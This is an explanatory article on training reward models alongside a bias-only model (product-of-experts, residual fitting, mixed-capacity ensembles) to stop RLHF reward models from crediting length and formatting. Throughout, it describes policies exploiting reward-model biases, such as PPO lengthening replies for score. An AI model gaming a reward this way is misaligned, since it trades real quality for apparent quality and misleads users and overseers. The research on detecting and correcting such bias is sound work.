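# Training a reward model alongside a bias-only model: product-of-experts and learned-mixin methods

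## Why reward models learn length and style, and what a bias-only model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for tuning a language model so that people like its replies better. Since nobody can write a formula for a good reply, developers collect human comparisons between replies and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which reply people prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its replies score higher. The policy also learns from errors in the score, so if the reward model gives extra credit for length, the policy learns to write longer replies. One remedy is to train the reward model alongside a second, deliberately shallow model that can learn little except this bias, and to discard the shallow model before training the policy.

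### Preference pairs, scores and policy training

The data come as preference pairs: two replies to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In some datasets human annotators supply the labels; in others developers take them from website upvotes or from the verdicts of another language model. A pair contains an order and no grades, so training needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Writing r for the score,

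P(chosen preferred) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The score difference is therefore the log-odds of the preference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Each pair's weight in the training update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability that the chosen reply is preferred, so a pair at 88% has a weight of 0.12 and a pair at 50% has a weight of 0.5. Both the loss and the weight are the same whether the lead comes from a correct answer or an extra paragraph.

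Once the reward model is trained, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples replies from the policy and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a penalty, the policy can drift into text unlike anything in the preference pairs, where the scores are unreliable. The objective is therefore the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from that of the starting model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) say this penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

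The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a biased score, but it does not remove the bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out the objective's known solution in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the longer one scores 0.1 points higher because of its length alone. At β = 0.05, the value Shen and colleagues used in their runs, the odds of the longer reply against the shorter rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Real training stops short of the exact optimum but moves the policy towards it.

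A simpler way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the language model's weights. The model writes n replies to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A length bonus in the reward model makes this selection favor the longer replies.

### How length and style become shortcuts

A feature makes a good shortcut if a network can compute it easily and it agrees with the label in most pairs. Length meets both conditions. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the longer reply was chosen in three datasets, then trained a reward model on each dataset. They also measured the correlation between score and length among eight replies to the same prompt.

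| Dataset | Longer reply chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to open questions, human labels) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical answers, upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic labels) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

An imbalance of 56 to 44 matters because the reward models are not very accurate. On WebGPT, always picking the longer reply achieves about half of the trained model's improvement over chance, and on the other two datasets a little less than half. The rule is also easy to learn, so a reward model is likely to learn it during training.

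The imbalance also depends on where the pairs come from. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the chosen reply was longer in 55.25% of pairs in a preference mix used with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Some developers skip annotation and treat a stronger model's reply as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. When the models were the 4-billion- and 0.6-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the chosen reply was longer in 81.66% of pairs, with a median gap of 510 characters.

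Formatting follows the same pattern. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and unpreferred replies in about 50,000 human votes from LMSYS Arena, a site where users choose between the replies of two chatbots. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred replies and 4.5% of the others, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, bold text appeared in 42.8% of the preferred replies and 16.8% of the others. Labels from a language model can therefore correlate more strongly with style than labels from people.

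The way scores change during training helps explain why such a cue takes over. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference of every training pair across several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing about them. The pairs with large positive differences were mostly ones in which the longer reply had won. The confident mistakes were overwhelmingly pairs in which the shorter reply had won but the model had judged by length. Much of what the model learns seems to come from a fairly small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the winner.

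An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that very few biased pairs can teach a reward model to prefer a format. They removed every pair containing lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model, and tested it on replies that were identical except that one had its list formatting stripped. The model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, close to the unbiased 50%. After they added pairs that rewarded lists, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. For bold text, the same proportion raised it from 57.5% to 88%.

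The 57.5% is evidence against solving the problem by cleaning the data, since that model had trained on no pairs with bold text. Balancing the data also has problems. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often at every length gap. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than guessing. Some of that drop was inevitable, because longer replies also win more often in the held-out pairs.

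Policies quickly learn to exploit a reward model's preference for length. In the WebGPT runs, PPO raised the average reply from 100 tokens to 230, and when Singhal and colleagues compared only replies of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. These annotators may favour length themselves, so the comparison is better evidence that the learned reward added little than that either policy was good.

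### The bias in current reward models

Those runs used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Developers have since worked hard on cleaner preference data, but the bias has persisted through much of that effort. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used public dataset, and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style and 70.6% of the time when the styles matched. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 42.4%, below the 50% expected from chance.

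*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using human votes. It tested five public reward models on pairs in which style favored the reply that people had liked less. The models agreed with people on 32.8% of these pairs on average, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. This average does not estimate everyday accuracy, because any model that favors style to some degree will score low on a test made up entirely of such conflicts. The effect on a policy is easier to interpret. Training Qwen3-4B on the score of one of the five models lengthened its replies from 274 words to 331, while an independent judge's quality rating rose from 4.24 to 4.29 on a ten-point scale.

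Length bias can also favour short replies. For a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, paired an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded, while several newer ones picked it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and appear to have overcorrected.

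Length bias here means the tendency to score longer replies higher than their content warrants. Some of a longer reply's higher score is deserved, since it may contain more of what the user needed. Lamparth and colleagues describe features such as length as partially informative about quality. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) found that a public reward model preferred a terse correct program to a commented buggy one 50.7% of the time, against 61.5% when the comments were on the correct program instead. They also warn that subtracting the part of a score that surface features predict can remove real information about quality, and that the subtraction itself gives no way of telling when it has.

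### A word counter as the second model

The remedy relies on length being easy to model on its own. Suppose a developer builds a scorer whose only input is a reply's word count. From preference pairs, it can learn only how well a difference in word count predicts the label. This scorer is the bias-only model. The developer pairs it with the main model, an ordinary reward model that receives the full prompt and reply. During training, the developer adds the two models' score differences and fits the sum to the labels. This combination is the ensemble. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model and uses the main model alone to supply the reward.

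Suppose the longer reply won in 60 of 100 pairs, and the word counter has learned to give the longer reply a 60% chance of winning. The main model has learned nothing yet and scores all replies alike, so the ensemble's predictions match the word counter's. Each pair pulls on the main model in proportion to one minus the probability the ensemble gave the winning reply. The 60 pairs won by the longer reply each pull toward length with a strength of 0.4, and the 40 won by the shorter reply each pull against length with a strength of 0.6. Both totals are 24, so the pulls cancel. Without the word counter, every pair would pull with a strength of 0.5, giving 30 toward length and 20 against, and the main model would start to reward length.

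The main model still learns from the residual, the part of the preference signal that the word counter does not predict, such as a factual error in a long reply or a direct answer in a short one. But the word counter cannot distinguish padding from substance, so if the longer replies in the data are better on average, it also absorbs the signal from that difference in quality.

### Where the idea came from

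The technique is older than RLHF. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, modelled complicated data by multiplying the distributions of several simple probability models and renormalising. Each expert enforces its own constraint; for sentences, one might ensure that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. In 2019 two groups concurrently used the product to keep a model from learning dataset biases, by deliberately making one expert weak. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, studied the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowd workers had often written contradictions by adding a "not", and a classifier that received only the second sentence reached 61.8% accuracy on a standard dataset where guessing the most common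 label gives 34.2%. They first trained a limited classifier like this one, then fitted a full model to what it left unexplained. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied the same scheme to inference, question answering and questions about images. If "green" is nearly always the right answer to some question in the training data, a model that receives only the question will learn that guess, and a model trained alongside it that also receives the image gains nothing by repeating the guess. Both groups tested the full model alone, on test sets where the old correlation no longer held. In RLHF the policy itself causes such a shift. The WebGPT policy, for example, moved to 230 tokens a reply although its preference data averaged 169. Shen and colleagues applied the scheme to reward models in 2023, training a 7-billion-parameter main model together with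 a 560-million-parameter bias-only model and discarding the small one before PPO.

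## Combining the two models: the product of experts as a sum of scores

Shen and colleagues took their ensemble from classification, where a model divides probability among a fixed list of labels. A reward model instead scores one reply at a time, and the score has no upper or lower limit, so the formula has to be adapted. For preference pairs, it simplifies to the sum of score differences in the word-counter example.

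### From class probabilities to score differences

For one training example, let p be the main model's list of class probabilities and b the bias-only model's. The simplest ensemble that Clark and colleagues tried is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

where softmax exponentiates each entry and divides by the total so that the results sum to one. Adding logarithms and then exponentiating is the same as multiplying, so the ensemble multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales. Suppose the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the main model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the bias-only model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the products are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. These rescale to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Both models favour entailment, and the product favours it more strongly than either does alone. A model that spreads its probability evenly has no effect on the result.

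A preference pair is a classification problem with two classes: reply A is better, or reply B is. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out, a Bradley-Terry reward model is already a softmax classifier over the two scores. Write Δmain for the main model's score for A minus its score for B, and Δbias for the same difference under the bias-only model. The main model then gives A odds of exp(Δmain) to 1, and the bias-only model gives A odds of exp(Δbias) to 1. Multiplying the class probabilities multiplies these odds, and rescaling leaves them unchanged, so

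P(A preferred) = σ(Δmain + Δbias).

In training, A is the chosen reply and the loss is −log σ(Δmain + Δbias). If the main model scores the chosen reply one point higher, it gives that reply a 73% probability. If the bias-only model gives it 80%, which is a lead of 1.39 points, the leads add up to 2.39 and the ensemble's probability is 92%.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a reward model with exactly this loss, using one score for quality and another for length. Chatbot leaderboards use the same additive form to separate a chatbot's ability from its style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) predicts the log-odds of each vote from the two chatbots' ratings plus a term for each difference in presentation between their replies.

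The sum also appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's score for a reply depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added α times the difference in token count to the score difference. This amounts to a bias-only model with a single weight set by hand. At α = 0.01, a value they used for dialogue, 100 extra tokens count for one point. Ordinary DPO produced replies roughly twice as long on average as those in the preference data, while the policies trained with the length term stayed much closer to the starting model. GPT-4 judged the replies and is known to favour long ones, so the most useful comparison is between policies with equal average lengths. In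 that comparison, the length term improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation over ordinary DPO with a stronger KL penalty that kept its replies short.

### The formula in the first reward-model version

Shen and colleagues kept the classification formula but replaced the probabilities with scores. Their combined reward is softmax(log r₁ + log r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scalar outputs of the main and bias-only models, and they use this reward in the usual pairwise loss. The formula does not work as written, because each output comes from a linear layer and can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The sign of a score is also arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged.

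The softmax causes another problem. It always returns 1 for a single number. For the two replies in a pair, it returns two probabilities that differ by at most 1, so the σ in the pairwise loss would never give the chosen reply a probability above about 73%, however clear the preference.

The formula makes sense if the quantities inside the logarithms are Bradley-Terry strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this older version of the model, in which every item has a positive strength and its score is the logarithm of that strength. An item's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength. Multiplying the two models' strengths for a reply adds their scores, and a softmax over the two replies then gives σ(Δmain + Δbias), with no second σ. The coherent reading of the formula is therefore a sum of score differences, although the equations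 do not establish what the training code computed.

### Why multiply: independence given the label

Clark and colleagues justify the product by showing that it is exactly right under one assumption. Let c be the label, x_b the bias features (for a preference pair, the difference in length) and x_r everything else about the prompt and the replies. They assume that x_b and x_r are independent given c, so among pairs that A won, for example, the length difference gives no information about the rest of the content.

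1. Bayes' rule, with x_r held fixed, gives p(c | x_b, x_r) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(x_b | c, x_r).
2. By the independence assumption, p(x_b | c, x_r) = p(x_b | c).
3. A second use of Bayes' rule gives p(x_b | c) ∝ p(c | x_b) / p(c). The factor p(x_b) is the same for every label, so it disappears in the rescaling.

Together these give

p(c | x_b, x_r) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c).

The bias-only model estimates p(c | x_b). If the ensemble fits the labels, the main model is left to estimate p(c | x_r), the judgement someone would make without knowing the lengths. Developers cannot train a model to do this directly, because they cannot give it a reply while hiding the reply's length. The product only encourages the main model to learn this estimate. The main model still receives the full replies, and nothing in its design prevents it from using their length.

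Clark and colleagues leave out the class prior p(c) because the labels were equally common in some of their datasets and they wanted to remove the prior in the others. For preference pairs, leaving it out introduces no error. Which reply counts as A is arbitrary, and swapping the two replies flips the label, so each label has a prior of one half. The log-odds given everything then equal the log-odds from length plus the log-odds from the rest. If length favours A by 4 to 1 and the content favours B by 3 to 1, the combined odds for A are 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

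He et al. start from the same independence assumption. They also assume that in deployment, the relation between the label and the bias features changes, while the relation between the label and the rest of the input stays the same. This is why they keep the main model and discard the bias-only model.

### How the bias-only model changes the gradient

The derivative of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), which is why a pair's weight in ordinary training is one minus the predicted probability of the correct label. With a bias-only model, the prediction comes from the ensemble, so the weight becomes

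1 − σ(Δmain + Δbias).

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) gives the version for any number of classes. In it, the weight on each class is its target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the ensemble's probability for that class.

| Bias-only model's probability for the chosen reply | Weight when the main model is undecided | Weight when the main model has the chosen reply 2 points ahead |
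|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When the bias-only model gives the chosen reply a probability of 50%, the weights are the same as in ordinary training. When it gives 5%, training still pushes the main model strongly toward that reply even if the main model already gives it 88%, because the ensemble gives it only 28%. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) identify the weaker model's confident errors as the examples that teach the main model not to rely on the shortcut.

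The method of He and colleagues, called DRiFt (debias by residual fitting), leads to the same gradient. It freezes the limited classifier before fitting the sum of the two models' scores to the labels. (Some later methods train both at once.) He and colleagues separate the loss into the full classifier's ordinary loss and an extra term. For a preference pair, the extra term is the logarithm of

σ(Δmain) · σ(Δbias) + (1 − σ(Δmain)) · (1 − σ(Δbias)).

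This is the probability that the two models would agree if each picked a winner at random according to its own probabilities. Less agreement means a lower loss, so training favours a main model that differs from the bias-only model wherever that is consistent with the labels.

He and colleagues consider two extremes. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, the extra term's gradient cancels the ordinary gradient and the main model learns nothing from that example. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the extra term is constant and training is the same as without it. When the bias-only model is correct but less certain, the main model still learns from the example. For instance, if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the main model gives every label the same probability, the example has a weight of 0.2.

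A bias-only model that is both correct and certain on most examples leaves the main model little to learn from. Sanh and colleagues tested this by adding a prefix to 20,000 inference examples. The prefix revealed the correct label in a chosen share of them and was random in the test data. When that share was 60% or more, an ordinary model's accuracy fell faster than that of a model trained in a product of experts. As the share approached 100%, the product-of-experts model's accuracy fell too, because the bias-only model made too few errors for it to learn from. Training can also take longer. The debiased classifiers of He and colleagues converged slowly, so the team trained BERT, a pretrained language model, for eight passes over the data instead of four.

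### The push towards length when the longer reply wins 80% of pairs

In the word-counter example, the pulls towards and away from length cancelled at the start of training. They also cancel when the longer reply wins 80% of pairs and the bias-only model gives it a probability of 0.8. Multiplying each group's share of the pairs by its weight gives a net push towards length of

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

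Without the bias-only model, it is

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

More generally, if the longer reply wins a share s of pairs and the bias-only model gives it probability b, the net push towards length is s(1 − b) − (1 − s)b, or s − b. The pushes cancel only when the bias-only model's probability matches the actual win rate. If s is 0.8, a bias-only model that gives 0.7 leaves a push of 0.1 towards length, while one that gives 0.9 leaves a push of 0.1 against it, and the main model starts to reward brevity. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, prove that, for classifiers, widening the gap between the bias-only model's probabilities and the observed frequencies makes the debiased model less accurate once the gap passes a threshold.

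### What the main model learns in the end

The cancellation describes the start of training, before the main model has learned anything. To find where training ends, consider a pair in which people prefer A with true probability P. The average push on Δmain is P − σ(Δmain + Δbias), which is zero when the ensemble's probability equals P. A main model flexible enough to achieve this for every pair ends with

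Δmain = log(P / (1 − P)) − Δbias.

This is the true log-odds minus the bias-only model's log-odds. Xiong and colleagues give the equivalent result for classification, where the best main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the bias-only model's. The table below continues the example in which the bias-only model gives the longer reply a probability of 80%, or log-odds of 1.39.

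| True probability that people prefer the longer reply | True log-odds | Main model's score difference | Main model's probability on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.39 | 20% |

Longer replies usually win in this dataset, so a longer reply that only ties with a shorter one probably has worse content. This is why, in the last row, the main model gives the shorter reply a much higher probability even though people are evenly split. The main model's probabilities are not forecasts of what people will choose, and its accuracy on new pairs from the same source should fall.

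Sanh and colleagues measured this trade-off in a BERT classifier for natural language inference. Training it in a product of experts reduced its accuracy on ordinary test data from 84.5% to 81.4%. They also tested it on sentence pairs with many words in common, a cue that ordinary models use to predict entailment. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on pairs where the cue was misleading and fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where it was correct.

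Real training reaches the optimum only approximately. Sun and colleagues note that preference datasets typically compare each reply with just one other, so the network has to infer P from similar pairs. A reward model also scores each reply separately, so it can match the formula only if the right-hand side can be written as one reply's score minus the other's.

### What happens when the assumption fails

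The formula for the optimum holds even if the independence assumption is false, but the main model's score difference then no longer measures what the content alone would predict.

Independence given the label was easier to defend for the inference datasets because the label came first. A crowd worker set out to write a contradiction and then chose the words. With preference pairs, the replies come first and the annotator labels them afterwards. According to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), the right way to make a classifier ignore a feature also depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

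Suppose length and quality are unrelated across pairs, and annotators favor both. Among the pairs that response A won, A probably had better content when it was shorter, because the content had to make up for the length. Length and quality are therefore dependent given the label, and the second step of Clark and colleagues' argument fails. More generally, two unrelated causes usually become related once the data are sorted by their common result, as Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010) describe in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*. They also show that leaving out one cause can change the odds ratio for the other, even when the two are uncorrelated.

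The bias-only model therefore underestimates the annotators' preference for length. In a medical example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a treatment raises every patient's log-odds of an outcome by 1, but the apparent effect is 0.79 when the analysis leaves out another influence on the outcome. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains that this shrinkage towards zero is general for log-odds.

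Applied to preference pairs, the same numbers mean that better content raises a reply's log-odds of winning by 1, worse content lowers them by 1, and being the longer reply raises them by 0.5. If the longer reply has the better content in half of the pairs, it wins 59.8% of them. A bias-only model that receives only length therefore learns log-odds of 0.40 instead of 0.5, and the main model ends up with a length bonus of 0.10. In the earlier calculation at β = 0.05, a bonus of about this size multiplied a longer reply's odds by 7.4. The pushes towards and away from length still cancel at the start of training, but the push towards length becomes the stronger one as the main model learns about content. If content changes the log-odds by 3 instead of 1, the bias-only model learns only 0.09 and leaves a bonus of 0.41.

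If longer replies really are better on average, the error is in the opposite direction. Suppose annotators ignore length, better content is worth 1 point, and the longer reply has the better content in 80% of pairs. The longer reply then wins 64% of pairs, and the bias-only model learns log-odds of 0.57 in its favour, entirely because of content. At the optimum, the main model would score the longer of two equally good replies 0.57 points lower. Clark and colleagues found a related over-compensation in synthetic data and corrected it by letting the bias-only model's weight vary from example to example.

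A model also should not always ignore the feature. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation, which even an ideal model has to use. Length can be irrelevant when a reply is padded, but it is part of the task when a user asks for a one-sentence summary. For the same two word counts, a word counter contributes the same Δbias in both cases.

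## Choosing and building the bias-only model

A developer can replace the word counter with a curve over length, a regression on several style features, or a neural network that reads the reply. The main model learns the true log-odds minus the bias-only model's log-odds, so it keeps any bias the bias-only model misses and loses any real signal the bias-only model picks up.

Suppose people prefer a correct reply to an equally long incorrect one 80% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.39. A bias-only model that just counts words scores the two replies equally, so the main model learns the full 1.39. A small language model that can detect some errors might give the correct reply a 70% chance of being preferred, or log-odds of 0.85, which leaves only 0.54 for the main model to learn. Once the developer discards the small model, the policy's reward for correctness is about two-fifths of what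 it would have been with the word counter.

### How much the bias-only model should learn

He et al. measured this drawback with three bias-only classifiers on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Always guessing the most common label gives 35.4% accuracy. They combined each classifier with several main models, including BERT and Decomposable Attention (DA), an older and weaker model that ignores word order.

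| Bias-only classifier | Input | Accuracy on its own | BERT trained with it | DA trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| Hypothesis-only | Second sentence | 52.5% | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Handcrafted features | Shared and unshared words, negation, length difference | 65.4% | 81.7% | 58.8% |
| Bag of words | All words in both sentences, without their order | 66.1% | 82.1% | 56.3% |

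The shortcuts still work in this test data, so some loss is intended. But He and colleagues warn that an input too limited to solve the task may still carry useful information. A bag of words narrows down what a sentence means without fully determining it, so only part of the 66.1% comes from bias. DA lost the most because it can learn little beyond what a bag of words provides. The method leaves the main model something to learn only if that model is much more capable than the bias-only model.

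The classifier's accuracy also does not show whether it has learned the right bias. The bag-of-words classifier and the handcrafted one, whose features were designed to capture word overlap, were about equally accurate. But on sentence pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest entailment, BERT did better in two of three categories when trained with the handcrafted classifier. In one of these categories, BERT's F1 score for non-entailment (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 11.9 after ordinary training, 40.3 with the bag of words and 61.0 with the handcrafted features.

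An experiment by He and colleagues showed the same advantage for a precise target. They added an artificial cue by writing a label before the second sentence. A bias-only model given only this cue would have the same effect as discarding the examples whose labels the cue revealed. Discarding them produced a more accurate main model than using the hypothesis-only classifier did, because that classifier had also learned genuine information. If the developer knows the cue, a bias-only model limited to it is the better choice.

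### Models that receive only counts

The narrowest option receives the number of tokens in each reply. The developer chooses a function f and sets

Δbias = f(tokens in A) − f(tokens in B).

If f is linear in length, its only weight is the value of one extra token. A nonlinear f can give the fiftieth token more value than the five-hundredth. In both cases, f can learn about correctness only through its correlation with length.

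A straight line may fit the length bias badly. Suppose length adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and the best-fitting line adds 0.002 points per token. For replies of 50 and 100 tokens, the line accounts for only 0.1 of the longer reply's 0.5-point advantage, so the main model learns the other 0.4. For replies of 300 and 600 tokens, length gives no advantage, but the line predicts a 0.6-point advantage for the longer reply, so the main model learns to score that reply 0.6 points lower.

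A flexible curve can remove too much of the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests two ways to correct reward models for length without retraining them. The first subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. The second uses locally weighted regression on replies of similar length to estimate the part of the score that depends on length, then subtracts it. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX, a public reward model, on RM-Bench.

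| Correction | Correct answer more elaborate | Styles match | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

The regression reversed the bias, so the corrected model did 20 points better when the correct answer was the plainer one. A curve trained inside an ensemble may behave differently, but it can also remove credit for quality that happens to vary with length.

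A small regression extends the word counter to other features. Shinoda and colleagues count characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and they compute the share of a reply's words that also appear in the prompt. List items are just as easy to count. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), which uses such features in a different debiasing method, adds lexical diversity and a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how much a reply agrees with or flatters the user. The regression multiplies the difference between the two replies on each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. It needs no constant term, because swapping the replies has to reverse the sign of the total.

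The developer should fit these weights together, because the features overlap. When Shinoda and colleagues penalised only length in FsfairX, accuracy also rose from 75.6% to 86.6% on pairs where the better reply had fewer paragraph breaks, and from 71.1% to 77.3% on pairs where it had fewer exclamation marks. Separate regressions for length and paragraph breaks would subtract much of the same effect twice.

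The regression also captures the real value of formatting. It gives a numbered list the same weight in installation instructions, where the list helps, as in a condolence note, where it is out of place. A sycophancy rating carries a greater risk of capturing real quality, because the language model that produces it reads the text, and agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

Fitting any of these models to preference labels works only if the labels contain the bias. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a standard reward model on a Skywork dataset in which the chosen replies were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The model's scores still rose with length on RM-Bench (correlation 0.53). A bias-only model that counts words would probably learn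 from those labels to favor shorter replies. The main model would then have to offset this by rewarding length more than it would after ordinary training.

### Models that read the text

A scorer that sees the reply without the prompt is the counterpart of the hypothesis-only classifier. It can learn length, formatting, tone and stock phrases without the developer having to list them. In an inference pair, the second sentence cannot entail or contradict anything by itself, so a classifier that does well on it alone is probably using habits of the crowd workers. But a chatbot's reply can be bad by itself, because it may contain an arithmetic slip, a contradiction or code that will not run, and it often makes the question obvious. A capable scorer would learn to penalize these faults, leaving the main model to learn mostly relevance and instruction-following.

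A small language model can receive both the prompt and the reply, so its size and training have to limit what it learns. Shen and colleagues used a bias-only model with 560 million parameters. They chose a small network and a higher learning rate because earlier work had linked both to learning simpler, coarser patterns. They also added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, which disrupts the meaning of the text but leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

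Without noise, this model is an ordinary small reward model. Adding enough noise leaves it little to use besides length, but the right amount is hard to know in advance. If the network averages over tokens, independent noise shrinks by the square root of the number of tokens, a factor of about 14 for a 200-token reply. The model could therefore still use the general topic or tone of a reply even when the noise hides every individual word.

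*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses similar noise in a bias estimator for process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. To make the estimator capture length, it rewards correlation between the estimator's output and step length, and penalises the same correlation in the main model. It also subtracts a fixed penalty per token, because a neural estimator can be unreliable on steps much longer than those in its training data. CoLD multiplies the main score itself by the estimator's output, so it is not a product of experts.

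Zheng and colleagues compared CoLD with the method of Shen and colleagues by selecting the best of 16 solutions from each of three language models. Compared with an uncorrected reward model, the older method chose shorter solutions for all three language models, but it raised average accuracy for only one, from 57.9% to 59.2%. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 46.3% and from 44.8% to 43.9% for the others. CoLD reached 61.5%, 49.3% and 45.9%, respectively. The older method's small noisy model has no explicit tie to length, so it may have absorbed some of the signal for correctness. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because CoLD differs in several other ways.

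The bias-only model can also be an output head, a small layer attached to the main network, as in ODIN's length head. A head adds almost no computation, but it usually receives the network's final representation of the prompt and reply, which contains everything the main score depends on. The developer therefore has to use the training target to restrict what the head learns.

Li and colleagues trained a two-layer head to predict which of two replies is longer, because recovering exact token counts from the representation was too difficult. They trained the reward model to make this prediction harder and never added the head's output to the reward. The length correlation on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. The same approach worked better on planted formatting bias. A standard reward model preferred the bold version of a reply 89.0% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the corrected model.

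### Mixed-capacity ensembles: low capacity as the definition of bias

Most of these designs require the developer to name the bias. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, dropped this requirement by assuming that very simple patterns are unlikely to generalise. They trained a low-capacity and a high-capacity model together and kept only the high-capacity one. The smaller model had at most half the parameters of the larger. Training minimised

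loss(ensemble) + 0.2 × loss(low-capacity model alone).

Either model could learn a simple cue, but the second term falls only if the low-capacity model learns it. Training therefore tends to make the low-capacity model learn simple cues, leaving complex patterns to the high-capacity model.

The high-capacity model might still learn part of the same cue. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues refitted the last layer of each model on every batch so that each predicted the labels as well as it could by itself. If both models then use a cue that favours one label by 4 to 1, the ensemble multiplies their odds to get 16 to 1, which is overconfident and raises the loss. Training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one of the models. This encourages the two models to be independent given the label, which the product of experts otherwise has to assume.

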